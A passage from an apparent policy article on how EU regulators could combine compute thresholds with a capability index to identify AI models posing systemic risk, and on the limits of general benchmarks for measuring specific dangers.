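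A regulator could therefore use compute and an index at different stages. A company would notify the regulator when it planned a training run above the compute threshold, and the regulator would later use the index to identify capable models trained with less compute. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its new powers, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few companies developing the most capable models. An index is well suited to identifying those models.

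Closer tests would have to measure specific dangers. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) argue that widely used benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks that the EU's rules address. Running more general tests would make the index more precise without showing whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

A low index value shouldn't exempt a model from scrutiny, because a specialised model can be dangerous without a high general score. The EU's power to designate individual models helps because the Commission can also consider a model's autonomy, tools and number of users. The risk of misuse is greatest when a company contests the compute presumption, because it has an incentive to present the lowest score it can defend. The Commission should therefore ask for evidence about specific dangers before it exempts a model above the compute threshold.
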